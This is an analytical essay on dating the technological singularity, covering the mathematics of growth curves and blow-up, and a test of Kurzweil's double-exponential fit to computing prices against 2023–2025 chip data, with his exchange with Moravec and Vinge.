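# Kurzweil's Trend Fits, Dynamical Growth Models and the Date of the Singularity

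## Growth curves, feedback equations and what a singularity date means

The technological singularity is a predicted transition in human history that would follow the arrival of superhuman AI (AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work). The prediction is based on the idea that progress may speed itself up if machines become good enough to design better machines. The statistician I. J. Good described this feedback loop in 1965, called it an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first machine able to start it would probably arrive before 2000. The word "singularity" spread later, through a 1993 essay by the mathematician and science fiction author Vernor Vinge and a 2005 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

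Forecasters have tried to date the singularity in two ways. Some fit a curve to past progress and extend it, as Kurzweil does with the price of computing. Others write an equation in which the rate of progress depends on the level already reached, and solve it to project future progress. Both groups use the same few growth curves.

### What forecasters mean by "singularity"

In mathematics, a growth equation has a finite-time singularity, or blow-up, if its solution goes to infinity at a definite date. The equation and the starting level determine that date.

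Most people who predict a singularity do not mean a mathematical one. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and expected it between 2005 and 2030, largely because computer hardware had improved so steadily. AI can cross that threshold without anything becoming infinite. Vinge also called the singularity the point where "our models must be discarded", and described science fiction writers running into "an opaque wall across the future". In this second sense, the singularity is a date beyond which predictions are of little use. Kurzweil's usage is close to this. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary that hides the interior from outside observers, and dismissed talk of infinity as irrelevant.

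*An overview of models of technological singularity*, by Sandberg, lists nine meanings of the term. One places the singularity at the moment when progress stops accelerating and begins to slow, which is nearly the opposite of a blow-up. Another is literally infinite progress, which Sandberg found few if any authors considered plausible. Some of the meanings also conflict. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that extending today's smooth curves to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both the claim that the future beyond that point is unpredictable and the claim that progress will then run much faster.

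The looseness matters because several technology executives now say that the singularity has begun. "We're now, like, in the singularity," OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said in July 2026. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026) explained this as a threshold at which AI can improve itself. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Jack Clark also dates the start to 2026, but because AI is speeding up science to a pace that humans struggle to follow. The founders of the payments company Stripe picked 1 January, while conceding that the term is "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". These are not blow-up dates and could not confirm or refute one.

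### Curves in time and equations for the rate

Let A be whatever the forecaster measures, such as world population or the amount of computing a dollar buys. To fit a curve in time, the forecaster picks a formula for A(t) and adjusts its constants until the curve is close to the data. The usual choice is an exponential with a constant doubling time, A(t) = A0 e^(kt), where A0 is the starting level and k is the growth rate. The formula describes past growth but doesn't explain why it should continue.

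A dynamical model instead starts from the rate of change. It has the form dA/dt = f(A), where f is a rule linking the speed at which A changes to its present level. The rule represents a cause, such as better computers helping engineers design the next ones. A critic can dispute the rule or add a missing factor and see how the predicted date changes. Sandberg thinks such models are useful mainly because their makers have to state their assumptions. But the modeller has to know f at levels of A that nobody has yet observed.

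The most common rule is a power law:

dA/dt = kA^a

The growth exponent a sets how strongly progress feeds back on itself, since doubling A multiplies the speed at which A grows by 2^a. Separating the variables gives A^(-a) dA = k dt, and integrating both sides gives a solution whose form depends on a.

- **a below 1:** A(t) = [A0^(1-a) + (1-a)kt]^(1/(1-a)). Growth never stops, but every exponential eventually overtakes it. With a = 0 the curve is a straight line, and with a = 1/2 it grows like the square of time.
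- **a equal to 1:** A(t) = A0 e^(kt), the exponential.
- **a above 1:** A(t) = [A0^(-(a-1)) - (a-1)kt]^(-1/(a-1)). The bracket starts out positive and shrinks steadily. When it reaches zero, A is infinite. This happens at T = 1/[(a-1) k A0^(a-1)].

With a = 2, the last solution simplifies to A(t) = 1/[k(T - t)], the standard case of hyperbolic growth, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, illustrates this with an example that goes back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. If computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and computers take over the design, the first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, the next three months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

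The growth rate of a hyperbola, its percentage increase per year, rises throughout. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) shows that a hyperbola has no moment at which slow growth gives way to fast growth, even though a plot may appear to show one. The growth rule alone does not fix the date T, which also depends on the starting level. Johansen and Sornette (2001) therefore call such a singularity "movable" in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*.

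### When growth reaches infinity

Under the power law, any exponent above 1 produces a blow-up. It is tempting to conclude that all superexponential growth, meaning growth that eventually outruns every exponential, ends the same way. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that it does not. The counterexample is

dA/dt = kA log A

With u = log A, the equation becomes du/dt = ku, so u grows exponentially and A is a double exponential, the exponential of an exponential: A(t) = A0^(e^(kt)), for A0 above 1. It eventually exceeds any ordinary exponential but is finite at every date.

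What separates the two cases is the time needed for the whole climb. A small step upward, dA, takes a time dA/f(A), the length of the step divided by the speed. Adding up all the steps from the present level to infinity gives

T = ∫ dA/f(A), from A0 to infinity

The solution blows up at T if this sum is finite and never blows up if it is infinite. (The rule f must also stay above zero, or growth stalls.) A must double infinitely many times to reach infinity, so it blows up only if the doubling times have a finite sum. Under exponential growth every doubling takes equally long, so the total is infinite. Under dA/dt = kA² each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the total is finite. Under dA/dt = kA log A the doublings get shorter, but only about as fast as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a series whose sum is infinite.

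Ord notes that merely replacing log A with its square brings the blow-up back. The condition also depends on f at every level up to infinity, so no finite amount of data can show whether a process satisfies it. For example, growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third would never lead to a blow-up if the pattern continued, although it looks like the approach to a singularity. A would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months.

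Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite in this way. The usual view is that the equation fails some time before T, because a limit it left out begins to matter. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) reports that some authors read a fitted singularity as proof that the growth is unsustainable, while others, especially in Big History, read it as a sign of a coming transition. The equation doesn't favour either reading. The model must stop working by T, but the reason could be superhuman AI, a shortage of resources or a plain slowdown.

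### Three curves with the same start

Suppose a quantity stands at 100 and initially grows at 5% a year. The table shows its value after t years on three curves, an exponential, 100e^(0.05t); a double exponential, 100 exp(e^(0.05t) - 1); and a hyperbola, 100/(1 - 0.05t). The double exponential solves dA/dt = 0.05 A log A in units that make log A equal to 1 at the start, so all three curves begin at the same level and growth rate.

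| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbola |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 111 | 111 |
| 5 | 128 | 133 | 133 |
| 10 | 165 | 191 | 200 |
| 15 | 212 | 306 | 400 |
| 18 | 246 | 430 | 1,000 |
| 19 | 259 | 488 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 272 | 557 | infinite |
| 30 | 448 | 3,251 | no value |

For the first two years the curves are the same to the nearest whole number. At year 5 the exponential is about 4% lower, but this gap overstates how easily a forecaster could tell the curves apart, because an exponential with a rate of 5.7% would pass close to all three of the early values on the other two curves. The double exponential and the hyperbola are even harder to tell apart. They differ by less than 5% halfway to the blow-up, and most of the difference appears in the last few years.

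The same problem arises in research on hyperinflation. *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation* compares an equation whose solution becomes infinite at a finite time with a version that advances in fixed time steps. The stepped version gives a double exponential, and the two are practically indistinguishable until the time left before the singularity is about one step.

### The logistic curve

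All three curves rise for ever, which few real processes do. The logistic curve, or S-curve, adds a ceiling L:

dA/dt = kA(1 - A/L)

While A is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential, with dA/dt ≈ kA. At 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is only 1% below k. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, where A is half the ceiling, and flattens out after that.

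An early record therefore gives a good estimate of the growth rate k but almost no information about the ceiling L. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example, a family of S-curves that are exactly exponential up to half their ceiling. Even infinitely many perfect measurements below that level would not show whether the ceiling was 1 or 5.

Optimists who extend an exponential cannot use the data to rule out a ceiling just ahead, and sceptics who fit an S-curve tend to predict the slowdown too early. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated inflection point stayed near the date of the forecast until the real one arrived. They report the same bias in real forecasts. Forecasters predicted an imminent peak in world oil production for decades while production kept rising, and a July 2020 paper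 predicted 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, less than a tenth of the number reached by the following year. *Forecasting* (2020) attributes the bias to a general tendency of fitted curves to flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows, whatever the fitting program.

A recent dispute over AI shows how hard it is to choose between growth curves from data alone. The evaluation group METR measures how long a task, in human working time, an AI system can complete half of the time, and found that this "time horizon" had doubled every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the same data and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025, already in the past. Their curve lies closer to the points, but they minimised the error in the horizon itself, which gives the newest systems most of the weight,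 whereas METR fitted its logarithm. Their inflection point also falls within six months of the last system in their data, from November 2025, and S-curves fitted too early tend to place the inflection near the end of the record. They themselves write that the data cannot rule out either curve.

### From data to a date

Every dated forecast of superhuman AI needs a measured quantity, a functional form for its growth, parameters fitted to data, and a level of that quantity treated as the threshold for superhuman AI.

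The apparent kind of growth can depend on which quantity is measured. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo rating scale. As Ord points out, Elo is the logarithm of a measure of playing strength, so the same programs have improved exponentially on the underlying measure. Taking the logarithm doesn't remove a blow-up, because a quantity and its logarithm go to infinity together. But a blow-up can still be an artefact of the measure. For example, a machine's mean time between failures becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes on a given set of tasks, which implies nothing about other tasks.

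As for the functional form, the table shows why the data seldom choose it. Forecasters pick it on theoretical grounds or out of habit.

Fitting the parameters adds further uncertainty. Under the power law, the time left before a blow-up is 1/[(a-1)g], where a is the exponent and g is today's growth rate. At 5% growth a year, the singularity is 20 years away if the exponent is 2, 40 years away if it is 1.5 and 200 years away if it is 1.1.

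The threshold has the least data behind it. Chalmers distinguished AI as intelligent as an average human, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. A forecaster has to choose one of these levels and then argue that a certain amount of computing power, or the ability to complete tasks of a certain length, corresponds to it. Chalmers rejected the argument from computing power because he thought the bottleneck was software.

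An exponential curve has no special date of its own, so dating a singularity from one requires a threshold. The essayist Kevin Kelly objected in The Technium that the point where such a curve seems to shoot upward is always "just about now". Kurzweil agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but replied that its consequences change with scale. Doubling a network of 10,000 nodes interests a few thousand specialists, he argued, while doubling one of 10 million changes the world.

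How much the threshold affects the forecast date depends on the curve. If superhuman AI arrives when the quantity in the table reaches 100 times its starting level, the exponential gets there in 92 years, the double exponential in 34 and the hyperbola in just under 20. If the true requirement is ten times higher, the exponential forecast slips by 46 years, the double exponential by 7 years and the hyperbolic by about two months.

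## Kurzweil's fit to the price of computing

Kurzweil bases his singularity date on one quantity, the price-performance of computing, which is the number of calculations per second that a fixed, inflation-adjusted sum buys. He fitted a double exponential to data from a century of computing machines and used it to estimate the years in which $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain, and later of all human brains together. He first published the formula in 2001, so it can now be compared with more than two decades of later prices.

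### The law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argued that technological progress speeds up because each stage supplies better tools for the next, as when engineers use existing computers to design better ones. Kurzweil also described a second feedback loop, in which people put more resources into improving computing as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

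In Kurzweil's account, each method of computing follows an S-curve. It improves exponentially until it nears its limits, and then another method takes over. He calls each method a paradigm and counts five: electromechanical calculators, relay machines, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, describes only the fifth. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe this pattern as a cascade of S-curves, each steeper than those before it. The law of accelerating returns is a claim about the envelope, the curve that runs along the top of the cascade.

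A chain of S-curves need not have an accelerating envelope. Suppose each technology ends up about 1,000 times better than the one it replaces, which is ten doublings. If a replacement comes every 20 years, the envelope is a plain exponential with a doubling time of two years. If replacements come at shrinking intervals, the envelope is superexponential, and if the intervals lengthen, growth is slower than exponential. S-curves are compatible with all three cases, so the case for acceleration has to come from the data.

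Kurzweil's data were 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale an exponential is a straight line, but his points curved upward. By Kurzweil's reckoning, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. (He also extends the law back to the origin of life, with a separate chart of evolutionary and historical milestones.)

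### The formula and the dates it gives

Kurzweil repeated the fit in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. With S for calculations per second per $1,000, it is

log10 S = 6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year - 1900)/100) - 11.00

The -11 sets a floor of 10^-11 calculations per second, which the curve approaches far enough back in time. The curve is 6 powers of ten above the floor in 1900 and 20.4 above it in 2000, so this height multiplies by 3.4 every century. Differentiating gives a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, which shrinks by the same factor every century.

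| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time in years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 1.2 |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 0.91 |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 0.88 |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 0.70 |

To get a date, choose a level for S and solve for the year:

year = 1900 + 100 × log[(log10 S + 11)/6] / log 3.4

Kurzweil puts the capacity of one human brain at 10^16 calculations per second. The formula gives 2022.9 as the date when $1,000 buys that much (log10 S = 16). For one cent to buy it, $1,000 must buy 100,000 times as much, or 10^21, which gives 2036.8. Ten billion brains come to 10^26, which $1,000 buys in 2048.7. These results agree with the appendix's dates of 2023, 2037 and 2049.

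The upward bend makes these dates so early. A plain exponential through the same values for 1900 and 2000 has a doubling time of 2.1 years. It reaches the computing power of one human brain for $1,000 in 2046 instead of 2023, and that of all human brains in 2115 instead of 2049. Kurzweil had data for the bend and differential equations meant to explain it, but his projections after 2000 depended on the bend continuing.

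### The forecast for 2023 against real hardware

Kurzweil's own later data provide the most convenient test of his fit. *The Singularity is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel, charts the best price-performance achieved in computing from 1939 to 2023. In an interview, Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*, he gave the end points as 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar for a German computer and 130 billion for a Google one. The Google machine is the TPU v5e, a chip built for neural networks. At 130 billion per dollar, $1,000 buys 1.3 × 10^14 calculations per second.

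The formula gives 1.1 × 10^16 for 2023, which is about 80 times too high. The essay *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) makes the same comparison and also finds a shortfall of two orders of magnitude. The formula dates from 2001 and the 2024 book uses 2023 dollars, but correcting for inflation would not quite halve the gap, because US consumer prices rose by less than 80% between 2000 and 2023. By the formula, computing should have reached the level of the TPU v5e at the start of 2017, six years earlier than it did.

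The price of a calculation depends on what counts as one. Computers store numbers in a fixed number of binary digits, or bits, and a chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers because each operation needs less circuitry. Scientific computing usually needs 32 or 64 bits, while neural networks can work with 16, 8 or even 4. Charts of hardware prices differ in the kind of calculation they count. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), for example, uses 32-bit arithmetic and warns that modern AI training typically runs on faster, less precise formats.

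Low-precision operations are the fair measure for this forecast, because Kurzweil stated in 2001 that his figures from 2000 onward assumed neural-network operations, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. Testing the formula with 32-bit arithmetic therefore applies a stricter standard than Kurzweil did. But the TPU v5e figure already uses 8-bit operations, so the factor of 80 remains after this allowance.

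The answer also depends on the type of chip, and even on which part of a chip one counts. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists several chips on sale that year, and the discussion below it includes a second count for one of them. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card for gamers, performs about 83 trillion ordinary operations per second. According to one commenter, its specialised units for neural networks perform 661 trillion 8-bit operations per second. So $1,000 bought 5 × 10^13 operations per second by the first count and 4 × 10^14 by the second. The higher figure exceeds the one for Kurzweil's Google chip, but the formula's value is still 26 times higher.

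For 2026 the best source is Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, which covers 24 types of AI chip sold from 2023 to the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, avoids choosing a single precision by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits per operation. Dividing the result by 16, 8 or 4 gives the approximate number of operations per second at that precision. The average dollar spent at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. A dollar spent on the best chip, Google's TPU v6e, bought 3.6 × 10^12.

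| Date and hardware | Operations per second per $1,000 | Formula too high by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023, RTX 4090, ordinary arithmetic | 5 × 10^13 | 210 |
| 2023, TPU v5e, 8-bit | 1.3 × 10^14 | 83 |
| 2023, RTX 4090, 8-bit | 4 × 10^14 | 26 |
| End of 2025, average AI chip, 16-bit | 9 × 10^13 | 1,300 |
| End of 2025, average AI chip, 8-bit | 1.8 × 10^14 | 630 |
| End of 2025, average AI chip, 4-bit | 3.5 × 10^14 | 320 |
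| End of 2025, TPU v6e, 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^14 | 250 |

All of these are peak speeds from specification sheets, which real programs seldom reach. The TPU v6e also has an advantage because Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas the Nvidia prices include Nvidia's profit. Whichever chip and precision are chosen from the table, the forecast missed by one to two orders of magnitude in 2023 and by two to three at the start of 2026.

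### Whether the acceleration has continued

Growth rates are a cleaner test than levels because much of the disagreement about units cancels out. A dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when Kurzweil was writing his 2024 book as it did when his 2005 book came out. Over the 18 years to 2023, that is a doubling every 16 months, the rate he quotes. The formula gives a 220,000-fold gain over the same period, or a doubling about every year.

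The fit was much more accurate before its publication in 2005 than afterwards, when it predicted growth that was too fast. Kurzweil's figures for 1939 and 2023, with the 11,200-fold gain after 2005 removed, imply an average doubling time of 1.63 years from 1939 to 2005. The formula gives 1.65 years.

A plain exponential would have predicted growth after 2005 better than the formula. Starting from the actual 2005 level, extending the average rate since 1939 would have given a figure for 2023 about 5 times too low, while the formula's growth would have given one 20 times too high. At face value, the doubling time since 2005 is 16 months, a bit shorter than the earlier average. But some of that speed-up comes from the move to 8-bit arithmetic. The RTX 4090 can do eight times as many low-precision operations per second as ordinary ones. Without that factor of eight, the doubling time since 2005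 is 1.7 years, slightly longer than before.

Other measurements give similar or slower rates. Epoch AI finds a doubling time of 1.7 years for the AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Kurzweil's formula gives 0.9 years, well outside that interval. The three-year record is short and uneven, with hardly any gain until mid-2024 and then a rough doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. But a longer comparison gives much the same rate. Measured in bit-operations, Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* put the doubling time at 2.1 years for graphics processors used in machine learning. For 32-bit arithmetic, AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* found that prices between 2011 and 2017 were falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared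 with about every four years previously.

In 2001 Kurzweil stressed that the points on the chart did not form a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but in 2024 he called the trend "a roughly straight line", which means plain exponential growth.

The LessWrong post defends the original curve by arguing that a doubling time measured over a few recent years captures only one paradigm, graphics processors, on the flattening part of its S-curve. The post adds that a new paradigm would then bring computing back to the long-run trend, as has happened before. Its author expected the superexponential trend to bring closer to a 1,000-fold improvement by 2030, compared with roughly tenfold for an exponential. If the improvement came at an even pace over the seven years, those forecasts would imply gains of about 15-fold and 2.5-fold for the period that Epoch AI measured, when the actual gain was 2.5-fold.

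A new paradigm could still arrive in 2028. But if we can explain any shortfall by saying that the next paradigm is late, no price data could ever refute the curve. Kurzweil did, however, give a date for the sixth paradigm, which he expected in the 2010s. AI chips have brought large gains since then, but they are still integrated circuits.

If the doubling time stays at 1.7 years, starting from the TPU v6e, $1,000 will buy the computing power of one human brain in about 2033 and of all human brains in about 2090. Doubling times from 1.3 to 2.1 years give ranges of 2032 to 2035 and 2076 to 2105. The first date is about a decade later than Kurzweil predicted, and the second is 27 to 56 years later. *Halfway to the Singularity* is more pessimistic, predicting that $1,000 will most likely buy only 10^15 to 10^16 calculations per second in 2045, and 10^19 at best.

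### Was the growth ever a double exponential?

The slowdown relative to the formula could mean that computing stopped accelerating, or that Kurzweil read too much into 49 data points. The most careful statistical work on this, *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011), supports him on the acceleration but not on the formula. It analysed six series: information storage, bandwidth and calculations per second, and the cost of each. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century.

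They kept only the technologies that no earlier one had beaten and fitted the solution of the power law dA/dt = kA^a, leaving the growth exponent a free. They also allowed for neighbouring points tending to lie on the same side of a trend, which makes a long series less informative than its length suggests. The exponent was statistically significantly greater than 1 in all six series, so they rejected the plain exponential.

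Each fitted curve is therefore hyperbolic and has a blow-up date, but Nagy and colleagues found the uncertainties "much too large to enable any meaningful timing" of the singularities. They then compared the hyperbola with Kurzweil's double exponential and with a broken exponential (two exponentials joined at a break, with faster growth after it). They scored the fits with the Bayesian information criterion, which favours curves that pass close to the data and have few adjustable constants. The hyperbola scored better than the double exponential in four of the six series but worse than the broken exponential in five.

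These differences were too small to settle which curve is right. Nagy and colleagues distrust the broken exponential as a forecasting tool, because a model that allows one break gives no reason to rule out another. But the later prices fit a broken exponential fairly well. If growth sped up once, around the middle of the twentieth century, and then stayed roughly exponential, a smooth curve fitted to the whole century would bend upward and overshoot afterwards. The economist William Nordhaus, whom they cite, found a major break in computing's progress around the Second World War.

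In a companion paper, *The singularity as a phase transition*, Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) complained that singularity forecasters had dismissed the hyperbola too quickly. They treated the date at which a hyperbola reaches infinity as the date by which the trend must change, and the trend in computing prices seems to have changed before then.

### The choice of machines

Kurzweil's curve joins machines that have little in common except that each gave good value in its day. A critic can object that this choice creates the trend, because an envelope built from record-holders can never fall, however badly the rest of the industry is doing. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, who keeps an updated version of the chart, acknowledges in *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024) that it omits "thousands of invisible dots below the line", including everything Intel has made in the past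 15 years.

Choosing where to divide the chart is just as awkward. Jurvetson warned Nagy and colleagues that one can tell any story by selecting segments, so they let a computer choose the break.

In remarks collected on a page titled *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil says that the price-performance trend runs through relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and that "you can't see where one type of hardware begins and another one ends". He told a TED audience in 2024, according to a transcript in The Singju Post, that nobody steered the trend, since for the first 40 years nobody knew it existed. He prefers price-performance to transistor counts or chip speeds because it reflects every kind of improvement, from circuit design to memory.

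This is a good reply to the charge of hand-picking. "The best machine available for the money" is a rule that one can state in advance, and it suits the question of what an AI developer could buy. Nagy and colleagues defend their use of record-holders on similar grounds, arguing that a series of the best performers is at least well defined when historical data are patchy. The reply is weaker as a defense of the units. The matrix-multiplying circuits that set recent records do one kind of low-precision arithmetic very fast, while a 1990s desktop processor handled many kinds of operations. The line is smooth partly because Kurzweil counts the operations of both as calculations. In any case, the forecast for 2023 fails on the machine that Kurzweil himself chose.

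Some critics doubt that the envelope can continue. One commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that transistors are nearing the size of atoms and that erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, however good the engineering. Kurzweil accepts that limits exist but thinks they are far off. In a reply reproduced in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, he argues that each calculation needs very little matter and energy, and that reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could cut the energy by many orders of magnitude. That may be true of physics in the long run, but it gives no reason to expect a doubling every 11 months in the 2020s.

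### From the curve to 2029 and 2045

To get his two famous dates from the formula, Kurzweil also needed an estimate of the brain's capacity, an assumption about software and a decision about what counts as the singularity.

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. By 2005 he had settled on 10^16 as enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does, and 10^19 for simulating the important details of every neuron and connection. A commenter on the LessWrong post thought the usual figure was at least ten times too high, arguing that connections do useful work far less often than 200 times a second.

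Uncertainty about the brain's computing power hardly matters if growth is doubly exponential. The formula reaches 2 × 10^16 eleven months after 10^16, and 10^19 in 2031. Kurzweil could fairly say that even large errors in the estimate would shift his dates by only a few years. With a constant doubling time of 1.7 years, however, going from 10^16 to 10^19 takes 17 years, so the uncertainty about the brain matters as much as the trend.

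In 1999, Kurzweil first gave 2029 as the date for an AI that passes the Turing test, in which judges who exchange text messages with a machine and with people cannot tell which is which. He wrote in both 2001 and 2005 that hardware alone would not be enough. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the rest of the argument: the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, databases of scans were growing at a similar pace, and working models of the brain followed soon after the data, so researchers would understand the brain well enough to copy its methods by the end of the 2020s. AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil never measured the progress of software in years or compared it with that of hardware. The six years between 2023 and 2029 are an allowance for software, and its length cannot be derived from the price curve.

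Kurzweil based the 2045 date on the ratio of the capacity of a year's new hardware to that of all living human brains. According to AI Impacts, he assumed that the world would spend about $1 trillion a year on computation by 2030. At 10^17 calculations per second per $1,000, a year's new hardware would then match the 10^26 calculations per second of all living human brains in the early 2030s. He did not call this the singularity, because it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. He put the singularity in the mid-2040s, when $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second and a year's new hardware would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

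These round numbers don't match his own formula, which gives about 10^19 per $1,000 in 2032 and 2.4 × 10^24 in 2045. The formula doesn't reach 10^26, and therefore the billionfold ratio, until late 2048. The ratio is also arbitrary, and AI Impacts and *Halfway to the Singularity* both note that Kurzweil never explains why a billion is the right multiple. A millionfold excess would move the formula's date to 2042 and a trillionfold one to 2055. With a constant doubling time of 1.7 years and constant spending, each further factor of 1,000 would instead add 17 years.

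Total computing power depends on spending as well as price, and spending has partly made up for the slower fall in prices. Buyers spent about $196 billion in 2025 on the chips that Epoch AI tracks. Those chips can perform about 3 × 10^22 8-bit operations per second, equivalent to three million brains on Kurzweil's estimate and three times the capacity of the chips sold in 2024. If the capacity sold each year kept tripling, it would match all human brains in 2032, as he forecast. But that would require spending to reach about $6 trillion a year by then and price-performance to keep almost doubling every year, as it did during the switch to Blackwell.

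In the 2024 book, Kurzweil still gives 2045 as the date of the singularity, but defines it as a merger in which people connect their brains to computers and expand their intelligence millions of times over. This requires advances in brain implants and nanotechnology, and a chart of computing prices can't show when those will happen.

### How 2029 looks from late 2026

The 2029 forecast has held up far better than the curve it was based on. Kurzweil recalls that AI experts surveyed in 2018 expected human-level AI around 2060. By May 2022 the consensus forecast on the site Metaculus was also 2029, and it later moved to as early as 2026, which put him "technically in the slow-timelines camp". As of late 2026, AI systems hold fluent conversations on almost any subject and rival leading specialists in parts of mathematics and programming, but they are still less dependable than good professionals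 in much long, open-ended work.

Whether that makes 2029 early, late or about right depends on the threshold. Kurzweil has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on a Turing test with stricter rules than most, and a machine that can already imitate human conversation for a few minutes might be close to passing it. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his forecasts, quotes him describing the 2029 milestone much more broadly, as an AI that can "do everything that any human being can do". That is a far higher threshold, close to superhuman AI if it means matching the best person in every field, and late 2026 systems have not reached it. With three years left, the 2029 forecast is no longer eccentric.

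Kurzweil's record suggests allowing for some delay in his forecasts. *Halfway to the Singularity* describes two reviews in which LessWrong volunteers assessed predictions he made in 1999. Of his 172 claims for 2009, they judged 42% true and 46% false. Of his 105 claims for 2019, they judged 24% true and 67% false. Many of the failed predictions for 2009 had come true by 2020, so his usual mistake was to expect things too soon.

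The date could still be right despite the failed price forecast, because it never depended on the $1,000 budget. At late-2025 prices, enough 8-bit arithmetic to match a brain, by Kurzweil's estimate, cost about $22,000 on the TPU v6e and $57,000 on the average AI chip. That is far more than he predicted for a home computer, but very little for a company that spends billions of dollars on chips. Researchers also didn't have to copy the brain from scans, as he had expected, because they could train large neural networks on text and other data. Kurzweil now credits cheaper hardware with making that approach workable, and he is probably right that it could not have succeeded at 1990s prices. But it only required computing to become much cheaper, which would also happen under a plain exponential trend.

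## The equations behind the fit, and the dispute between Kurzweil, Moravec and Vinge

Kurzweil also tried to explain the curve he had fitted. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he derived a double exponential from equations in which knowledge and computing power increase each other. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already written similar equations, but with solutions that go to infinity at a definite date. They discussed the difference with Vinge in letters published in 2003 as the *Singularity Math Trialogue*.

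### Kurzweil's two derivations

Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

V = c1 W and dW/dt = c2 V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c1c2 W, so W = W0 e^(c1c2 t). W grows only exponentially, even though computers in the model already help to design their successors.

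Kurzweil's price data bent upward, so he added the resources devoted to computation, N, and assumed that they grow exponentially, N = c3 e^(c4 t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to N times V:

dW/dt = c1c2c3 e^(c4 t) W

W = W0 exp[(c1c2c3/c4)(e^(c4 t) - 1)]

This is the double exponential. The growth rate of W is c1c2c3 e^(c4 t), which rises exactly as fast as N. The acceleration, which is the second level of exponential growth, therefore comes entirely from N. Kurzweil assumed that N grows exponentially, and no equation in the model explains why it should.

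Sandberg asks why the resources should grow independently of knowledge. This is a good question because Kurzweil himself says that people invest more in computing as it becomes more cost-effective. If N is proportional to W, the equation becomes dW/dt = kW², whose solution blows up in finite time. Even if N rises only as W^0.1, the growth exponent is 1.1 and the solution still blows up. Sandberg concludes that any positive feedback from W to N would have this effect. That is slightly too strong, because if N rises as the logarithm of W, the result is a double exponential again.

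The derivation also fits the price data poorly. If the growth rate is proportional to N, then N must have risen 3.4-fold over the twentieth century, or 1.2% a year, because the growth rate of Kurzweil's fitted curve rose by that much. Kurzweil put the resources available for computation (N) at about $1 trillion a year in 2005, so the model implies about $280 billion a year in 1900, when the industry made mechanical calculators and punched-card machines. Actual spending must have grown far more than 3.4-fold, so each extra dollar bought much less acceleration than the model implies.

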